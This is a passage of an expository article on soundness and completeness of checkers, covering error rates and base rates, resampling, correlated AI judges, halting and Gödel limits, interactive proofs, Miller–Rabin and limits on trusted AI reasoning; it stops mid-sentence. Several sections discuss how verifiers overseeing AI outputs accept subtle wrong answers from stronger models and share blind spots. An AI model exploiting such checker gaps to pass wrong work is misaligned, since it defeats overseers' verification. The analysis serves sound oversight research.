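# Soundness and completeness as separate properties of a checker

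## Error rates, base rates and the cost of each mistake

Soundness and completeness are all-or-nothing. One accepted wrong output ends the first, and one rejected right output ends the second. Outside formal proof, few useful checkers have either property, so what an overseer can hope to know about a checker is a pair of rates: α, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, and β, the share of right outputs that it rejects. A sound checker has α = 0 and a complete one has β = 0. (The reverse doesn't quite hold. A test suite can show α = 0 on ten thousand sampled outputs and still pass a wrong one that nobody sampled.)

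What the overseer actually wants to know is how likely an accepted output is to be right, and α and β don't settle that by themselves. It also depends on the base rate π, the share of submitted outputs that are right before any checking. Of everything submitted, a share π(1−β) is right and gets through, and a share (1−π)α is wrong and gets through anyway. So, by Bayes' rule:

share of accepted outputs that are right = π(1−β) / (π(1−β) + (1−π)α)

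Suppose a producer is right 1% of the time, as a model might be on problems near the limit of its ability, and submits 1,000 right outputs and 99,000 wrong ones. A checker that accepts 5% of wrong outputs (α) and rejects 10% of right ones (β) will accept 4,950 wrong outputs and 900 right ones, so only about 15% of what it accepts is right. Lowering α to 0.1% reduces the false acceptances to 99 and raises that share to about 90%. If the checker keeps this lower α but rejects half of the right outputs, it accepts 500 right ones and 99 wrong ones, and the share is still about 83%. Eliminating false rejections while leaving α at 5% would only raise the share from 15% to 17%.

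*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) applies the formula to automated security findings at the same base rate, with α = 1% and β = 10%. With these rates, 47.6% of accepted findings are correct.

The asymmetry between the two error rates is easier to see in odds. *Odds Law* (2026) states that acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is right by (1−β)/α. With α = 5% and β = 10%, the factor is 18, which raises odds of 1 to 99 to 18 to 99. Reducing β from 10% to zero would raise the resulting odds by only about 11%, and β lowers them severely only when it is close to 100%. Reducing α tenfold or a thousandfold raises the odds by the same factor. By this formula, α has to be below about 1 in 11,000 for 99% of accepted outputs to be right when the base rate is 1% and β = 10%.

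When the base rate is high, the same checker's acceptances become reliable and its rejections become unreliable. If the producer is right 90% of the time and the checker still has α = 5% and β = 10%, 99.4% of accepted outputs are right. But the checker rejects 18,500 of every 100,000 outputs, and 9,000 of those are right, so a rejected output is almost as likely to be right as wrong.

Real checkers differ in which mistake they make more often. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use to train language models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, one language model acting as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model (a network trained to score answers), accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones, though on different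 data with artificially corrupted wrong answers. If those rates carried over to a producer that is right half the time, 71% of the answers the language model accepted would be right, compared with 97% for the reward model.

A checker's error rates depend on the producer as well as the checker. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, using its original unit tests as the checker and a much larger test suite as the standard of correctness. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o, presumably because better programmers make subtler mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a steeper rise in α, the share of wrong outputs accepted, which went from 32% to 83% for a checker with no answer key as the producer got stronger. An α measured on last year's producer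 is therefore out of date. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, also found that an α measured before training a model on the checker's verdicts does not predict how the training turns out.

### Drawing again until something passes

Many AI systems use resampling, in which the producer keeps trying until the checker accepts an output, and the overseer receives that output. On each attempt, the checker accepts a right output with probability a = π(1−β), accepts a wrong one with probability b = (1−π)α, and otherwise rejects. The probability that the loop ends on a right output is a + (1−a−b)a + (1−a−b)²a + …, which sums to a/(a+b), the same as the base-rate formula. The average number of attempts is 1/(a+b).

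With a base rate of 1%:

| α | β | First accepted output is right | Average attempts | Right output accepted first, within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 15% | 17 | 15% |
| 5% | 0% | 17% | 17 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 90% | 100 | 57% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 83% | 167 | 38% |
| 0% | 50% | 100% | 200 | 39% |

At α = 0.1%, rejecting half of the right outputs instead of a tenth raises the average number of attempts from about 100 to about 167 and lowers accuracy by seven points. At α = 0, it would only raise the number of attempts. If an overseer can't get α below 5%, a budget of a million attempts doesn't help, because the loop ends after 17 on average, usually on a wrong output.

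In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined whether a weak model could match a strong one if given enough attempts. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 per task on MBPP, a similar set. They used the original tests to accept or reject programs and the extended tests to judge whether the accepted programs were correct. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. For many of them, that share was so large that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

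This is consistent with Iyengar, who found the higher α in the stronger models, because stronger models also have a higher base rate of right programs. For example, if β = 0, a producer that is right 10% of the time and gets 1.5% of its wrong programs accepted will have 88% of its accepted programs right. A producer that is right 90% of the time and gets 31% of its wrong programs accepted will have 97% right.

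Averages over many tasks can also mislead. On any single task, the hundredth attempt is as likely to be correct as the first, but across a mixed set it is less likely to be correct, because the tasks still open after 99 rejections are mostly hard ones. With α = 1% and β = 0, an accepted answer is right 99% of the time on a task where the producer succeeds on half its attempts, and 9% of the time on a task where it succeeds once in a thousand. Stroebl and colleagues saw this effect in their data, where the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones rose with the number of attempts.

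The claim that false rejections only use up attempts has two exceptions. The first, which Stroebl and colleagues mention, is a checker that rejects every correct solution to some problem, so no number of attempts is enough. They did not know whether this happens in practice. The second is when there are too few attempts to replace the rejected solutions. Iyengar studied an AI agent that repaired real software faults on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with a language model scoring each repair. When the agent had a single attempt, submitting everything solved 32.5% of the tasks, while submitting only what the checker accepted solved 25.1%, because the checker rejected some good repairs.

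### What each mistake costs

Whether 83% is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake does. Let A be the harm from accepting a wrong output and R the harm from rejecting a right one. If an output is right with probability p, the average harm is (1−p)A from accepting it and pR from rejecting it. Accepting does less harm on average when p exceeds A/(A+R). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful, and 90% if a false acceptance is nine times as harmful as a false rejection.

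The odds from the worked example are upper limits on A/R. At a base rate of 1%, the verdicts of a checker with α = 5% and β = 10% are worth acting on only if a false acceptance costs less than about a fifth as much as a false rejection. If α is reduced to 0.1%, the limit rises to nine times as much. If β is also raised to 50%, the limit is five times as much.

Stroebl and colleagues effectively applied this rule to their programs. A right program earned one point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and a task with no passing program scored nothing. At a penalty of 4, a passing program needs an 80% chance of being right to break even. They allowed up to 200 attempts per task and replayed the process 1,000 times in shuffled order. At that penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even with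 computation treated as free. At a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. At low penalties it varied much more, because the share of wrong programs rose only slowly with extra attempts for the Code Llama models.

Even for the same task, R depends on how easy it is to try again. If another attempt is easy, rejecting a right output only means one more draw, so R is small and the bar for acceptance should be high. If there is only one attempt, R is the whole value of the answer. This is why the SWE-bench checker did harm with one attempt but can be useful with several.

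A checker that can decline adds a third cost, D, for passing the output to a slower and better checker. Assume that the better checker makes no mistakes. Declining is then the best choice when accepting and rejecting would both have an expected cost above D, which happens when p lies between D/R and 1−D/A. With R = 1, A = 9 and D = 0.3, that range is 30% to 97%, so the first checker would decide only the clear cases. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies such pairs of checkers for language models. False rejections and calls to the slower checker use time and computation, while false acceptances reach the user as wrong answers. With the producer and both checkers fixed, keeping both error rates low may require more calls to the slower checker.

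### Moving the threshold

Most checkers that aren't proof kernels produce something like a score, and somebody picks the threshold above which an output passes. Suppose the scores of wrong outputs are normally distributed around 0 and those of right outputs around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1 gives α = β = 16%. Raising it to 2 lowers α to 2.3% but increases β to 50%. At 3, α is 0.13% and β is 84%. Raising the threshold doesn't make the checker any better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Plotting 1−β against α for every possible threshold gives the checker's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and changing the threshold only moves the overseer to a different point on that curve.

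Better evidence improves the trade-off between the two errors. If more tests or a closer reading push the scores of right outputs up to around 4, a threshold of 2 gives 2.3% for both errors. A threshold of 3 gives the same α of 0.13% as before, but β falls from 84% to 16%. A lower rate of false acceptance is therefore hard to interpret without the rate of false rejection. If false rejections rose, the improvement may come only from a stricter threshold.

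An overseer with plenty of attempts can keep raising the threshold, using more attempts for each accepted output. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) works out how far this can raise accuracy. As the threshold rises, accuracy on a given problem approaches πs/(πs + 1−π), where s is the slope of the ROC curve at its strict end, the value that (1−β)/α tends to as the checker accepts less and less. At a base rate π of 1%, a slope of 18 caps accuracy at 15% and a slope of 1,000 caps it at 91%. A checker escapes the cap only if its strictest settings accept some right outputs and no wrong ones, or if its slope grows without limit. Drawing a fixed number of outputs and submitting the one with the highest score leads to the same limit. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), written in parallel, adds the producer's coverage of good answers to the same analysis.

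Accuracy with only a few attempts is a poor guide to the cap, and an overseer can learn almost nothing about the cap from it. With few attempts, the overseer uses loose thresholds, which sit at the opposite end of the curve from the one that determines the cap. Dorner and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the curve's shape, two checkers can have the same accuracy up to any given budget even if one ends at 100% and the other at zero. On a question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, several checkers performed almost identically up to three samples and then diverged widely.

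Iyengar's October 2026 paper is the latest in this line of work. It gives the exact success rate for any finite number of attempts, which is the formula behind the last column of the resampling table, and uses a small labelled trial to choose the number of attempts and the strictness of the checker. On SWE-bench Verified, this method led to using no checker for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. The paper also offers a partial remedy for the rise in α with the producer's ability. For 16 of 19 reward models tested on MATH-500, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than those from its 8-billion-parameter sibling. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each producer so that 90% of its right answers passed. This remedy can't be applied to a suite of pass-or-fail tests, because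 it has no threshold to reset.

### Combining checkers

Another way to get better evidence is to use more than one checker. With three checkers, each with α = 5% and β = 10%, assume that their mistakes are independent, so that if one accepts a wrong output, the next is no more likely to accept that output than any other wrong one. If all three must accept, α falls to 0.05³, or about 0.01%, but β rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, because a single mistaken rejection is enough to reject a right output. If one acceptance is enough, α rises to about 14% and β falls to 0.1%. A majority vote makes both error rates lower than a single checker's.

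| Rule | α | β | Accepted outputs that are right, at π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| All three must accept | 0.01% | 27% | 98% |
| Any one is enough | 14% | 0.1% | 7% |
| Majority of three | 0.7% | 2.8% | 58% |

Each acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness by 18, so three independent acceptances multiply them by 5,832. Three mediocre checkers produce such a large factor only because we assume they are independent. People run several independent proof kernels on one formal proof in the hope of a similar gain.

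Suppose the checkers' mistakes are not fully independent. Each checker still has α = 5%, but 1% of wrong outputs have some feature that gets them past every checker, and the remaining mistakes are independent. Requiring all three to accept now gives α of about 1%, eighty times the figure in the table, and the share of accepted outputs that are right falls from 98% to 42%. Adding a hundred more checkers of this kind would not bring α below 1%. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) gives a general version of this result, in which errors in a blind spot common to all the checkers survive any number of them.

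### When checkers make the same mistakes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) examined how independent AI checkers are in practice, using nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority label among 100 human annotators.

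Kohli computed the correlation between the errors of every pair of models, which averaged 0.391. For k voters with average correlation r, a formula from survey statistics, k/(1 + (k−1)r), gives the number of effective votes, which is the number of independent voters whose average would be as noisy as the panel's. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 have 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise that number only to about 2.6.

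The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, only 0.2 points better than the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, at 71.8%. Kohli simulated nine judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, and their majority was right on about 94%. Even when the real judges were unanimous, which happened on 319 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their votes had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%.

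Kohli deliberately included many items on which humans disagree, and on those items a judge's "error" may only be a vote for the second most popular reading. That probably explains some of the overlap, but not most of it. On the items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes, and on a separate task of picking the better of two answers, with fixed correct choices, it had 1.99. Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem either, since the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are no longer the newest, and all the tasks were classification, so the figure of 2.18 may not hold for other models or tasks.

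Iyengar's data show that the damage depends on the subject. Eight AI judges marked 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, and a third of those answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine calls (each to a judge picked at random) did not help, because it raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. A majority vote amplifies the verdict most judges already give, even when it is wrong. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final accuracy by 4.8 points at 64 attempts. There, only a minority of the judges accepted the typical wrong answer, so the others could outvote them.

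Better ways of combining judges' votes might recover some of the benefit lost when their errors are correlated. *CARE* models the biases that judges share, such as a preference for long answers, and separates them from the signal of quality. In Kohli's tests, established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than a simple majority vote on another. Gupta and Joshi consider the disagreement unresolved.

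Asking one checker the same question several times is a weaker form of the same idea. It works when the check is random and each run has its own chance of catching the flaw, but rerunning a fixed test suite adds nothing. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this rechecking from generating new outputs, and warns that a learned judge giving the same verdict repeatedly does not establish that it is sound.

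For mathematical proofs, though, repeated checking does help when a single reported error is enough to reject the proof. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, had language models examine a proof several times and rejected it if any pass found an error. Majority voting over the same passes achieved almost nothing, because any single pass rarely spots a flaw and the passes that miss it outvote the one that finds it. In the most efficient version, the model reads the whole proof, then each half, then smaller pieces. On 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, this lowered GPT-5-mini's α from about 34% to 18% and raised β from 8% to 15%. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) explicitly uses the number of passes to control how strict the checker is, since each extra pass can only add rejections.

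Some of that rise in β came from mistakes in the human grading. Huang and colleagues rechecked 20 proofs that human graders had marked correct but GPT-5 had rejected under this scheme. Nine contained critical errors, nine had minor slips, and GPT-5's objection was nonsense in only two. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense.

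## What theory says about having both properties at once

Better evidence eases the trade-offs described so far, but logicians and computer scientists have proved limits that no amount of evidence or computing power removes. Whether these limits apply depends on what the producer has to submit.

A checker can be both sound and complete if the producer submits a formal proof, which is a list of lines in a fixed symbolic language. Each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a few rules, such as the rule that "A" and "if A then B" give "B". A short program can check every line against the axioms and rules, and it finishes after the last line. Unless the program has bugs, as some real proof kernels have had, it accepts every valid proof and nothing else.

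Having both properties becomes difficult when the producer submits a bare statement or a computer program, and the checker must determine without further help whether the output is right.

### The program that a sound checker can't accept

Some programs finish and others run forever, for instance because they contain a loop whose exit condition never comes true. Let a "right" program be one that finishes. Suppose that a checker, A, is sound and always reaches a verdict. Now write a program G that does the following:

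1. G reads its own source code and hands it to A.
2. If A accepts, G enters an endless loop.
3. If A rejects or declines, G stops.

If A accepted G, G would run forever, and A would have accepted a wrong output. A is sound, so this can't happen. A therefore rejects or declines G, so G reaches the third step and stops. This makes G a right program that A fails to accept.

This argument doesn't depend on how A works, so improving A doesn't help. Adding G to a list of approved programs doesn't help either, because that creates a new checker, and the same method produces a new program that the new checker can't accept. Alan Turing used this kind of argument in the 1930s to prove that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

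A checker that tests whether programs finish can be both sound and complete if it doesn't always have to give a verdict. It can run the submitted program and accept if the program finishes. This checker never accepts a program that runs forever, and it eventually accepts every program that finishes. But while a program is still running, an overseer may not be able to tell whether it will ever be accepted. Adding a time limit guarantees a verdict, but the checker then rejects programs that would have finished after the limit.

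No checker can accept exactly the programs that never finish, even with unlimited time. If such a checker existed, it could be run alongside the one that waits for the program to finish. One of the two would eventually accept, which would settle whether the program halts, and Turing showed that no method can settle this for every program. Many safety properties have the same limitation. If a program ever deletes a protected file, somebody watching it will eventually see that happen, but no amount of watching establishes that it never will.

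In 1951, Henry Rice extended Turing's result to every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program sorts every list correctly. To find out whether some program P halts, we could write a new program that first runs P, ignores the result, and then sorts its list by a reliable method. The new program sorts correctly if P halts and returns nothing if P doesn't, so the checker's verdict on it would reveal whether P halts. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop, and a checker can get those right every time.

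Designers of program checkers therefore have to choose which kind of error their checkers will make. A Java compiler, for example, rejects a program that stores text in a variable meant for whole numbers, even if that line is in a branch that never runs. Programmers put up with these false rejections because they can rewrite the line.

That remedy works more widely than Turing's and Rice's theorems might suggest. The theorems apply to checkers that must handle every possible program, but a producer can choose which programs to submit. The producer can write code that the checker can analyze, or attach a formal proof that the code behaves as it should. The checker then just has to check the proof, and the only correct programs it rejects are those whose producers couldn't find a proof.

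### Truths without proofs

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no sound proof system can prove every truth of arithmetic if a program can check its proofs and its language can express statements about adding and multiplying whole numbers.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem follows from the halting problem, though Gödel's own argument was different. Statements such as "program P halts" can be translated into statements about whole numbers. Suppose a sound system proved every true statement of arithmetic. To find out whether P halts, a computer could go through all possible texts in order of length and check whether each is a proof of "P halts" or of "P never halts". One of these statements is true, so its proof would eventually turn up, and the computer would have decided the halting problem. Since no program can do that for every P, some true statement has no proof in the system.

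In any reasonably strong system, the truths in this argument that the system cannot prove all have the form "P never halts". When P does halt, a full record of its run serves as a proof that it halts. Mathematicians can add an unproved truth as a new axiom, but the larger system will still be unable to prove some other truths.

A proof kernel can therefore accept every valid proof in a system that cannot prove every true statement. It is hard to say how often mathematicians run into true statements that their system can't prove. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release included solutions to 372 major open problems, under 10% of those the company gave its models. Some of the remaining problems may have no proof or disproof in the usual systems, but presumably most have one that the models didn't find.

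### Letting the checker ask questions and toss coins

An ordinary proof is a finished text. The complexity class NP consists, roughly, of the problems for which every true claim has a short proof of this kind that a computer can check quickly. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying all the possibilities, but anyone who receives the 300 names can check the 44,850 pairs. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are harder to solve than to check. Whether they are right is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026).

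In the 1980s, computer scientists began to study interactive proofs, in which a prover (the producer) tries to convince a verifier (the checker) of a claim by exchanging messages over several rounds. The verifier can toss coins and base its questions on the results. It has to work quickly, while the prover can have unlimited computing power and may cheat.

In an interactive proof system, completeness and soundness are two separate probabilities. *On Completeness and Soundness in Interactive Proof Systems* (Furer, Goldreich and colleagues, 1989) uses a definition in which an honest prover convinces the verifier of any true claim with probability at least 2/3, and no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim with probability above 1/3. Repeating the exchange and taking the majority result brings both error probabilities as close to zero as the overseer likes. *Probabilistic Proof Systems*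 (Goldreich, 2008) describes this explicit error as the tradeoff for the advantages such systems have over ordinary proofs.

The soundness bound in an interactive proof holds for every false claim and every cheating strategy, because the only source of chance is the verifier's coin flips. This is a stronger guarantee than a measured α, which changes with the producer.

The classic example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of the pairs. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A proof that two graphs are isomorphic is short, since the renaming itself is the proof. Showing that they are not isomorphic seems to require ruling out every renaming, and for graphs with 100 points there are about 10¹⁵⁸ of those. Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found an interactive proof that avoids this. Each round goes as follows:

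1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs by tossing a coin.
2. It renames the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover answers which of the two graphs it came from.
4. The verifier rejects the claim if the answer is wrong.

For example, two graphs might each have four points and three lines, with the lines forming a chain in the first graph and all meeting at one point in the second. Renaming the points never turns one graph into the other, so an honest prover can always recognise the graph and answer correctly. This may take enormous computation for larger graphs, but the prover has unlimited computing power.

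Now suppose a cheating prover claims that two chains, 1–2–3–4 and 2–4–1–3, are not isomorphic. There are 12 ways to label a four-point chain, and random renaming produces each of them with equal probability from either starting graph. The graph the prover receives therefore contains no information about the coin, so the prover answers correctly half of the time, whatever its strategy.

If the verifier accepts only after k correct answers, it has perfect completeness and accepts a false claim with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. For k = 20, that is about one in a million.

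The coin must stay secret in this version, because a prover who could see it would always answer correctly. But Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that any claim with an interactive proof also has one without secrecy, in which the verifier just sends the prover its coin tosses as it makes them. Computer scientists call this an Arthur–Merlin game, where Arthur is the verifier and Merlin is the prover.

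### Why perfect soundness costs more than perfect completeness

The verifier in the graph example never rejects a true claim, though it could accept a false one. Furer and colleagues proved that every interactive proof can be converted into one with this property, called perfect completeness, but that almost none can be converted into one with perfect soundness, where the verifier never accepts a false claim.

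They start from an Arthur–Merlin game in which the verifier tosses k coins in total. For a true claim, all but a small share ε of the possible coin sequences lead to acceptance when the prover is honest. For a false claim, the share that leads to acceptance is at most ε, whatever the prover does. Repetition can make ε smaller than 1/(3k). The converted game then works like this:

1. The prover sends k "shifts", each a string of k zeros and ones.
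2. The verifier tosses its coins as before, but the two parties play k copies of the original game at once. Each copy uses the verifier's coins with one of the shifts applied, which flips the coins wherever the shift has a one.
3. The verifier accepts if any copy ends in acceptance.

Suppose the claim is true and the prover picks the shifts at random. A particular coin sequence then fails in all k copies with probability at most εᵏ. There are 2ᵏ coin sequences, so the probability that any of them fails in every copy is at most (2ε)ᵏ. With k = 100 and ε = 0.1%, this is below 10⁻²⁶⁹. Since the probability is less than one, some choice of shifts leaves no sequence that fails in every copy. An honest prover with unlimited computing power can find that choice and win every time.

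For a false claim, the shifts don't help the prover much. The coins in any one copy are still random, so each copy accepts with probability at most ε, and the probability that at least one of the k copies accepts is at most kε, or 10% in the example. Furer and colleagues showed that a prover can't exceed this bound by coordinating its answers across the copies. If a strategy beat ε in one copy, a prover could use it to beat ε in the original game by simulating the other copies. Playing the converted game ten times and requiring ten acceptances lowers the 10% to one in ten billion, and it adds no false rejections because the honest prover never fails.

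The third step combines the checkers in the most lenient way, by accepting if any one of them accepts. The prover chooses the shifts so that the copies never all fail, which makes β exactly zero.

An interactive proof can be made perfectly sound only if the claims it proves already have short ordinary proofs. Suppose the verifier never accepts a false claim, whatever its coin tosses and whatever the prover does. Then a written record of the coin tosses and messages from any accepting conversation is itself a short ordinary proof. Anyone can check that the verifier would have sent those messages given those coins, and that it would have accepted at the end. A true claim has at least one such record and a false claim has none, so the problem belongs to NP.

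A record of the graph protocol is not a proof in this sense, because the prover can guess correctly 20 times by luck even when the graphs are isomorphic. Twenty correct answers convince the verifier, who knows that it tossed the coins honestly, but they shouldn't convince a stranger who finds the record later.

Requiring α to be exactly zero thus limits an overseer to claims in NP. Accepting an error of, say, 2⁻¹⁰⁰ lets it check any claim that has an interactive proof. In 1989, Furer and colleagues could name only a few natural problems, such as graph non-isomorphism, that had interactive proofs but weren't known to be in NP. Later work, cited by Fortnow, showed that interactive proofs cover exactly PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time. One such problem is deciding who wins from a given position in the board game Hex,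 on a board of any size. A winning strategy includes a reply to every sequence of moves by the opponent, so it is usually far too long to write out, but a prover can still convince a fast verifier that it exists. Researchers generally believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE is much larger than NP, so the gain is not certain to be large.

The false acceptances that an interactive proof allows are also harder to exploit than those of a test suite. A gap in a test suite stays in the same place, so a producer can find it and keep using it. In an interactive proof, whether a false claim is accepted depends on coins that the verifier tosses after the prover makes the claim, and the prover can't learn to predict fair coins. This is part of the appeal of interactive proofs as a basis for AI debate, a proposed method of overseeing AI systems.

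The soundness guarantee fails, however, if the coins are predictable. Furer and colleagues point out that the probabilistic guarantees assume ideal coin tosses and may not hold for the pseudorandom numbers that computers often use instead. Perfect completeness doesn't depend on the coins, so a faulty random number generator can cause a verifier of this kind to accept false claims but not to reject an honest prover.

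### A primality test that never rejects a prime

Encryption software needs large prime numbers and commonly finds them by running the Miller–Rabin test on random odd numbers. The test is complete but very slightly unsound.

To test an odd number n, the software writes n − 1 as 2ˢ·d, where d is odd. It picks a random base a between 2 and n − 2 and computes the remainder when aᵈ is divided by n. If the remainder is 1 or n − 1, n passes. Otherwise the software squares the result up to s − 1 times, taking the remainder each time, and n passes if n − 1 ever appears. If n − 1 never appears, n is certainly not prime.

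A prime n always passes. By Fermat's little theorem, raising a to the power n − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, so the sequence of squares ends at 1 after s steps. Either the sequence starts at 1, or the value just before the first 1 is n − 1, because 1 and n − 1 are the only remainders whose squares leave 1 when n is prime. In both cases n passes.

Composite numbers usually fail. For example, 221 is 13 × 17, and n − 1 = 220 = 2²·55. With the base 137, the software gets 188 and then, after squaring, 205. Neither is 1 or 220, so it rejects 221. With the base 174, it gets 47 and then 220, so it wrongly accepts 221. Only four of the 218 possible bases lead it to accept 221.

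For any odd composite number above 9, at most a quarter of the bases lead to a false acceptance, so α is at most 4⁻ᵏ after k rounds with fresh random bases. After 20 rounds, this is below one in a trillion. As with any checker, the chance that an accepted number is prime also depends on the base rate. Among odd numbers of 1,024 binary digits, about 1 in 355 is prime. If every composite number passed as often as the bound allows, only about 1% of the numbers that passed one round would be prime, compared with 99.97% after ten rounds. Most composite numbers fail much more often than the bound requires.

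In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a fast primality test that makes no errors in either direction, but people still prefer Miller–Rabin because it is much faster. Choosing Miller–Rabin's bases at random matters when the numbers come from someone else, because if the software always uses the same short list, an attacker can construct a composite number that passes for every base on it.

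### Accurate, trusted and as able as a person

The halting argument also has a version about AI systems and the people who rely on them. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider a system that can answer a question or decline, and they define three properties:

- The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. Declining doesn't count as wrong, so this is soundness for every answer the system gives, whether yes or no.
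- A group of people trusts the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
- The system reasons at human level if, for every question that some human can answer with a proof, it has at least some chance of answering correctly.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. Take an accurate system A that judges whether programs halt, and the program G that does the opposite of what A predicts. As before, A can't accept G, so G halts. But people who trust A assume that it is accurate, so they can use the same argument to prove in a few lines that G halts, which answers a question that A can't answer.

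This short version needs A to be deterministic and always to reach a verdict. Panigrahy and Sharan remove both assumptions with a modified program that takes two inputs, a program P and a step-by-step record of A's run on P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always halts, the modified program runs P on the same two inputs and returns something different from P's result. Otherwise it returns zero. If A is accurate, the modified program always halts, because it only runs programs that always halt. But if A could reach that verdict about the modified program, the program could be given its own code and the record of that verdict as inputs. It would then have to return something different from what it returns, which is impossible, so A has no chance of giving the right answer about the modified program.

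The proof that G halts relies on A being accurate and on people trusting that it is. If A were accurate but nobody knew it, nobody could use its accuracy as a premise. If people trusted A mistakenly, the premise would be false, and G might run forever.

A finite version of the result covers real systems, which run for a limited time. Suppose a program queries A about whether it will still be running after a billion steps, stops at once if A answers yes, and otherwise loops forever. If A answered yes in much less than a billion steps, the answer would be wrong, so A has to decline. Somebody who trusts A can show in a few lines that the program can't stop within the billion steps. Panigrahy and Sharan derive similar results for planning and for finding routes through a network, and for any behavioural property that Rice's theorem covers, under some conditions on A. One of these properties is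 whether a program ever enters a harmful state.

Humans have an advantage in these examples because they are outside the system. A second AI system that assumed A's accuracy could just as easily prove that G halts, though it would have a program of its own that it couldn't judge. People have similar limits. No member of a group can correctly prove the sentence "no member of this group will ever prove this sentence", although an outsider may be able to see that it is true. John Lucas and Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that human minds surpass any machine, and a central objection is that humans can't be certain of their own soundness either. Panigrahy and Sharan explicitly distance themselves from that argument and don't claim that human reasoning is superior overall.

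The three definitions are also much stricter than ordinary usage. People call a system accurate if it is wrong rarely enough, but the formal definition rules out a system that gives even one wrong answer in a billion. Panigrahy and Sharan partly address this with a version for systems that give probabilities, which only have to be within 0.25 of the true value. For any such system that always responds, there is a program that halts with probability at least 99% but that the system always declines to judge.

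"Human level" is even further from its ordinary meaning. The system must have some chance of answering every question that any human can answer with a proof, so a leading mathematician who can't follow a colleague's specialty would not qualify. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, more speculatively, that programs which call the system judging them may not be far-fetched once AI systems are general-purpose. But the argument works only if the program also acts against the verdict, and an overseer loses little if the checker declines to judge such programs.

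Trust in the formal sense is the hardest kind to find in practice. An overseer usually trusts a checker because it made few mistakes on a large sample of outputs. That may justify relying on it for similar outputs, but it doesn't prove that the checker is right about G, which was written to defeat it. Without the premise that the checker is right about G, the overseer can't prove that G halts either.

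## Proof kernels and the statements they check

A proof assistant is a program for writing formal proofs. Its kernel is the small part that alone decides whether a proof is valid, so people can rely on a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. AI has made this much more important because it can quickly write proofs that nobody will read in full. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, took 20 person-years and about 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

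Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Checking a proof is therefore a lot like the check a compiler makes when it rejects text stored in a variable meant for numbers:

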